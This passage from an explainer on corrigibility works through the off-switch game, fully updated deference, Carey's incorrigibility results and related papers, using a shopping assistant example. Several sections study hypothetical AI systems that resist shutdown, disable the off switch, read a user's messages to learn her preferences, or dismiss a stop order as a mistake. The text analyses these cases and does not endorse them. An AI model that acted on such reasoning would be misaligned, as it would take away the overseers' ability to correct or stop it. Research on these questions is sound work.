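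The utilities also depend on what the model is doing. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. They asked the same questions both by themselves and as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of 50 outcomes stayed much the same, but the typical exchange rate between two outcomes changed by a factor of 2.47. On the curve above, a shift of only 0.9 in b would produce this change. A rate measured in one setting may therefore not hold in another. People's answers also change with the wording, as Tversky and Kahneman showed, so this instability doesn't distinguish models from people.

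Even a stable ranking may not be a motive. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models judged the entries without being told whether each was written for a high-ranked or a low-ranked outcome.

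| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome instead of low-ranked | 51.2% |
| Added appeal to make an effort | 76.8% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, but not when the outcome at stake was one they had ranked highly. This counts against reading a fitted utility function as a set of goals. It doesn't rule out that the rankings affect other behaviour, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their top-ranked option in over 60 per cent of open-ended questions. Zhou and Ackerman also had no human participants, and a professional translator might well work equally hard whichever charity stood to gain.

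A model's choices are as ambiguous as Ada's. A model that picks one outcome over another may prefer that outcome, may be reproducing what people tend to write, or may be giving the kind of answer its training rewarded. The models wrote worse entries for harmful causes, which fits a preference against harm. But the researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so a learned habit of holding back would produce the same result.

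## Whether uncertainty keeps a system open to correction

Nobody can be certain that a system has learned what people want, so people need a way to stop it when it goes wrong. Researchers call a system "corrigible" if it lets people correct it or turn it off. A capable system might resist shutdown even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, because it can't pursue its goal once it is off. The best-known argument for preference uncertainty is that a system unsure of its goal has a reason not to disable its off switch.

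### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this argument into a game between a person and a robot. To apply it to Ada, suppose the assistant is considering a non-refundable rail season ticket. The ticket has a utility U to her, which is 10 if she likes to travel often and −10 if she would rather stay at home. The assistant gives the first possibility a probability of 0.6. It has three options:

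- It can buy the ticket at once and bypass the off switch, which yields U.
- It can tell Ada its plan and wait. She then either lets it buy the ticket, which yields U, or switches it off, which yields 0.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.

Suppose Ada knows what she wants and never makes a mistake. She will allow the purchase if U is positive and press the switch if it is negative, so waiting yields either U or 0, whichever is larger. That can't be less than U or less than 0 in any single case, so its average can't be less than the average of either:

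E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Buying the ticket at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and waiting yields 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The gain from waiting, 4, is the value of the information in Ada's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this gain is positive whenever the machine thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even if the assistant were 99 per cent sure she wanted the ticket, waiting would yield 9.9 and buying 9.8.

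The result depends on the assistant treating Ada's decision as evidence about U. If a random fault switched the assistant off half the time while it waited, waiting would yield only 1. An assistant that kept only the mean utility function would treat Ada's decision like such a fault, so it could only lose by letting her press the switch.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose Ada makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever decision is right. Waiting then yields

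0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This is less than the 2 from buying at once if e is above 0.4. The limit falls as the assistant becomes more confident.

| Probability that Ada wants the ticket | Buying at once | Waiting, if she never errs | Highest error rate at which it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

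In this example, the limit equals the assistant's probability that buying is wrong. The assistant therefore waits only if it thinks Ada is no more likely to be wrong than it is. If it is certain, it waits only for somebody who never makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as a general result and give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch, because it knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

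Under the noisy-choice formula with β = 0.1, Ada would make the wrong decision about the ticket 27 per cent of the time. The assistant would wait if it put the probability that she wanted the ticket at 0.6, but not if it put it at 0.8.

For a machine whose beliefs about U form a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting as

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C).

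Here π(U) is the probability that the person allows the action, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and P(C) is the chance that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term is large when the machine is very unsure and her decisions follow her preferences closely. The second is what the machine would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) removes the assumptions about bell curves and noisy choice, which it describes as unrealistic. It shows that for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, the machine's decision depends on five statistics.

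A designer could make the assistant wait more often by making it less confident than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. If the correct probability is 0.95 and Ada errs 30 per cent of the time, waiting yields 6.5 and buying yields 9. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Designers may still accept that loss to protect against errors in the posterior.

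For the assistant to wait, the expected benefit of Ada's judgment must also exceed the loss from interrupting her. If interrupting her reduces the payoff by 1, an assistant with a probability of 0.95 won't wait even if she is a perfect judge, because her judgment would raise the expected payoff by only 0.5.

The original game also assumes that the off switch works if the robot doesn't disable it. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a LessWrong post, extends the game to several rounds and more actions. It makes explicit that the person can't force the robot to shut down, and that a corrigible robot chooses to shut down when told. If Ada errs 30 per cent of the time and the assistant starts with a probability of 0.95, her order to stop lowers it only to 0.89. Buying the ticket would still have an expected utility of 7.8, so an assistant that could continue after hearing her would buy it.

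### Fully updated deference

In the game, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion, Ada's decision is the assistant's only source of information about her preferences. If there are other sources, the assistant may do better to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself. Suppose it could find out for certain whether she wanted the ticket by reading all her messages, and that doing so reduced the payoff by k. This would yield 6 − k, compared with 6 − 10e for waiting. If she errs 10 per cent of the time, the assistant does better to read her messages whenever k is below 1. It also has a reason to disable the switch first, because she might otherwise stop it before it has finished.

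Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) based his main objection to the argument from uncertainty on this point. He calls the objection the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains it with a deliberately silly example. A powerful machine thinks people are equally likely to want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer shouts and runs for the off switch. The machine concludes that people don't want blue paperclips and has to choose what to do next.

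Suppose the machine has two theories left, and the best outcome under each scores 100 if that theory is true and 0 if the other is. Suppose also that letting people turn the machine off would score 60 under the true theory.

| What the machine does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Continues with blue paperclips | 0 |
| Switches to red paperclips | 50 |
| Switches to yellow staples | 50 |
| Makes half of each | 50 |
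| Allows the shutdown and leaves people to pursue their own aims | 60 |
| Avoids the shutdown, learns which theory is true, then acts on it | 100, minus the cost of learning |

The machine would let people turn it off if it could not avoid the shutdown. With a thousand equally likely theories instead of two, a guess would score only 0.1, and the machine would have much more reason to accept a shutdown. But a machine that can safely learn the answer for itself does even better by resisting.

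Resistance would do no harm if the machine then learned what people really wanted, but in the example people want neither paperclips nor staples. The machine can ask them for their favourite colour, receive an honest answer and fill the universe with paperclips of that colour. Its prior contains no hypothesis under which this is a mistake, so more evidence won't correct the machine. Yudkowsky argues that it has a reason to protect itself even before it finishes learning, if it can foresee a time when it will have gathered all the useful evidence and act on the result.

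Giving the machine doubts that no evidence can settle would not solve this problem. Like the agent with the coin in the sealed box, the machine would act on its mean utility function, so it would have no more reason to accept a shutdown than a machine with a fixed goal.

Making human behaviour uninformative doesn't help either. The machine defers to people because its model implies that their behaviour depends on which utility function is true, so it can learn about that function by watching them. Without that dependence, it can't expect their decisions to be better than its own guess. Even if people would choose an action that scores fairly well under every remaining hypothesis, a more capable machine can probably find one that scores better under all of them.

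Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility* describes an extreme case in which a machine believes that its utility function depends on something inside its programmers. A sufficiently advanced machine might take the programmers apart to learn everything about them, then carry on. People would want it to suspect that its whole method of learning from them is faulty, and that they need to be able to observe and correct it. Ordinary uncertainty doesn't produce this attitude, because the machine averages over all the possibilities it can represent and then acts. Arbital suggests that the right attitude may have a fairly simple core that doesn't depend on the details of human values, but offers no formal version.

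A commenter on that article asked whether the machine could start with a high probability that most outcomes are terrible, so that it might take only small steps until it knew more. This would discourage it from taking anybody apart, provided it counted that as a possibly terrible outcome. But this again depends on getting the prior right, and the effect would last only until the machine became confident.

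### Replies to the objection

One reply is that the objection is about a faulty prior rather than deference. If the machine's prior includes the true utility function and the machine learns correctly from evidence, it will refuse a shutdown only when it expects refusing to be better for people by their own standards. A less capable machine may misjudge this, but a more capable one should do so less often. On this view, the paperclip machine fails because its designers gave the true utility function a probability of zero, and they should fix the prior.

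Stuart Russell made a similar argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky, reported in the Astral Codex Ten essay. He said that the machine in the example is certain of something false, which should never happen. Russell added that if its final utility function were only slightly wrong, and people got 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine. Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops learning when gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects that any learning rule anyone can state today would end with a mean utility function so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about.

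Russell's other argument was that avoiding a shutdown in order to learn is itself an action, so the off-switch game applies to it too. If the machine isn't sure that people would let it continue, because it might use scarce resources or block a railway line, it should ask. If continuing is certain to be harmless, nobody needs to object. This works if the machine correctly judges what might be harmful. An assistant that gave no weight to Ada's privacy would be certain that reading her messages was harmless, so it would have no reason to ask.

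In the essay's account, the disagreement between Russell and Yudkowsky comes down to whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Russell's position makes sense if it can't, and Yudkowsky's if it can.

A weaker form of the objection remains after the reply about priors. Uncertainty makes a machine defer while it is still learning, but designers wanted an off switch in case the learning went wrong. If the switch is reliable only when the learning procedure is correct, it doesn't protect them from an incorrect one. Still, if learning will continue for a long time, an uncertain machine may defer for long enough to be useful, and researchers may be able to improve their models of people in the meantime.

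The essay calls a machine a "sovereign" if its values are so good that people never need to correct it, and "corrigible" if it accepts correction even when its values are bad. Yudkowsky accepts that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than a full description of them, so looking for one is progress towards a sovereign. But a machine with such a rule still wouldn't let anybody edit it, whether the rule was perfect or missing a line.

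They also disagreed about whether anyone could build such a machine. The essay argues that deep learning offers no obvious place to insert uncertainty about human preferences, and Russell replied that future systems may combine deep learning with more programmable methods. The Minecraft assistant is some evidence for Russell's view, since it combined neural networks with search. But its designers could define every possible house within the game, while Yudkowsky's doubts were about giving a system goals that refer to things in the outside world.

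### A prior that leaves something out

Carey (2018) argues in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a value learner has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction only if the instruction gives it information about which actions are valuable. He constructs scenarios in which an error in the set of possible reward functions removes that reason. This can happen without a superintelligent machine or an outlandish goal.

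Suppose the programmer of Ada's assistant forgot that some people would rather stay at home, so the assistant thinks the season ticket is worth either 10 or 4 to her, with equal probability. Buying it therefore has an expected value of 7. The assistant is uncertain about her preferences but not about whether it should stop, because she should allow the purchase under both hypotheses. It expects no gain from letting her decide. If she errs 5 per cent of the time, the expected value of waiting falls to 6.65, so the assistant buys the ticket at once. If she presses the switch anyway, the assistant will treat it as a slip.

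Carey therefore recommends looking for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions. For example, a developer might be able to verify one small module, but probably not an entire prior and set of reward functions. He also discusses why simple attempts to add such a guarantee to a value learner have problems.

### When each side knows something different

The off-switch game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption and find that a machine may bypass the switch even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

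In their main example, an assistant has code meant to delete files from a person's computer. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Only the person can see the version, and only the assistant can see the type of code. Running the code has the following payoffs, and not running it is worth 0.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
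|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person can base her decision only on the version. She stops the code on version 1.0, where it is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The expected payoff is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. The two do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The expected payoff is then (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, which is the best they can achieve. When the assistant waits, she can also infer that the code is modern.

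The assistant in this game has no preference uncertainty, because both players know the payoffs. When it defers, it does so because the person knows a fact about her computer. Garber and colleagues prove that if the person's information makes the assistant's redundant, there is a best strategy in which the assistant always waits, and if the assistant's information makes hers redundant, there is one in which it never waits. The assistant's deference therefore depends on who has useful information about the decision, regardless of whether that information concerns a preference or a fact.

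Garber and colleagues found counterexamples to the natural expectation that the assistant will defer more as the person learns more. One has three versions of the operating system and two types of code, A and B.

| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If the person can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait, and the expected payoff is 1. If she can see the full version number, the assistant should run code A without asking and wait only with code B, which raises the expected payoff to 1.33. Her extra knowledge allows the code to run in every case except the one worth −5, but only if the assistant uses waiting to signal that it has code B. Giving the assistant less information can also make it defer less.

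The problem is solved if the assistant can tell the person everything it sees. In the game with two versions, the person could then run the code only when it was compatible, for an expected payoff of 2, and the assistant could always wait. Limited communication may not help. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the assistant one more possible message changes its best policy from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

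These results describe the best joint strategies in a single round, assuming that the person is rational and that giving feedback doesn't reduce the payoff. Since both players want the same payoff, the person would have chosen in advance to have the system bypass the switch. Garber and colleagues still consider the bypassing a concern because a payoff function may not capture everything people care about. They also leave open how often cases like their counterexamples arise in practice.

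### Deference as a separate objective

If uncertainty can't guarantee deference, a designer could make deference a separate objective. Nayebi's January 2026 workshop paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five objectives, in order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid large or irreversible effects, and do its task. The agent adds them up with weights that prevent gains on the task from outweighing the other four.

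Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10, and the weights on the five objectives are 100, 60, 50, 45 and 1. Waiting scores 1 on the first objective and acting without approval scores −1, so waiting adds 200 to the weighted total. Telling the truth can change the total by at most 100, avoiding irreversible effects by at most 45 and the task by at most 20. These add up to 165, which is less than 200, so the agent waits. An assistant built this way would wait for Ada's approval of the season ticket whether it was 60% or 99.9% sure that she wanted it, and no matter how often she made mistakes.

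Nayebi proves that in a one-round version of Garber and colleagues' game, every best policy for this agent waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and does its task only within those limits. If developers learn the objectives imperfectly or the agent plans imperfectly, the chance of a violation grows at most in proportion to the error. The proof doesn't rely on preference uncertainty. But the first objective directly rewards waiting, so the result mainly shows that the other objectives can't override it. Developers of a real system would still have to specify what counts as waiting, a working switch and the truth. Nayebi says his framework isn't ready to use with current language models.

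An agent that accepts correction also isn't necessarily beneficial. Nayebi proves that neither property implies the other. If Ada approved nearly every bad purchase, an assistant that always waited for her would still do harm. Nayebi guarantees that the person is no worse off on average than if the agent had shut down at once, assuming that she stops the agent whenever she expects its action to be worse than a shutdown, and that a shutdown does no harm on average.

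He extends the result to agents that act over many rounds and create other agents, which inherit the same five objectives. The theorem's conditions are very restrictive. The smallest safety margin, which is less than the weight on avoiding irreversible effects, must exceed 2γ / (1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, where the discount factor γ is how much a payoff in the next round counts relative to the same payoff now. Four of the weights are at least as large as the one on irreversible effects, so γ must be below 1/9. The agent must therefore discount the future steeply, whereas the usual fear is of machines that resist shutdown to pursue long-term goals. The theorem's bound on benefit to people is also informative only if the worst expected payoff from the task, when the agent behaves safely, is at least the highest payoff possible in one round.

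Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker rewrites the agent. He proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate these rules, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Making corrections easier to understand

Other researchers keep the distribution over goals and try to make the machine more responsive to what people do. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) use "corrigible" more narrowly than the off-switch literature does. Their robot is corrigible if a person can redirect its guess about her goal through her actions, and their game has no off switch.

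In their example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. One possible goal, the "side shape", needs both new blocks at the side. The other, the "mixed shape", needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. An ordinary learner assumes that the person acts as if she were working alone. She would then always start at the side for the side shape, and do so half the time for the mixed shape. If the robot's initial probability for the side shape is b and she places a block at the side, Bayes's rule raises it to

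2b / (1 + b).

If b is 0.25, this is only 0.4, so the robot adds a block on top and completes the mixed shape. If she starts on top instead, the robot adds a block at the side and completes the same shape. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants the side shape can't get it, however rational the robot assumes she is. This happens even though the robot's prior includes her true goal and it updates correctly given its assumptions.

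Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot assumes that the person anticipates how an ordinary learner would interpret her. Under that assumption, someone who wanted the mixed shape would start on top, because a block at the side might mislead the learner. So the robot takes a block at the side to mean that she wants the side shape. As the robot's assumed level of rationality for her increases, the probability it gives that shape approaches 1, provided it started above 0.

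One round of this reasoning provably produces the best possible joint strategy in "action-separable" games, where every goal has its own signal and the person loses nothing by sending it. The proof covers the limit in which both players are perfectly rational, and the tests used a simulated block-building task. The method takes about as long as solving the task with the goal already known.

The new robot could do worse with people who don't think about how it will interpret them. Suppose such people want the side shape 25 per cent of the time and the mixed shape the rest of the time, and choose at random where to start the mixed shape. The ordinary learner always builds the mixed shape, so it is wrong 25 per cent of the time. The new robot misreads everyone who starts the mixed shape at the side, so it is wrong 37.5 per cent of the time. In reply to concerns of this kind, Lazarski and Fernández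 Fisac say that their robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate.

That control depends on the goal being among the robot's hypotheses, so the method doesn't solve Carey's problem. And once the robot assigns a probability of 1 to a goal, Bayes's rule can't lower that probability. If Ada accidentally gave such an assistant the wrong signal, nothing she did afterwards would change its estimate of the goal.
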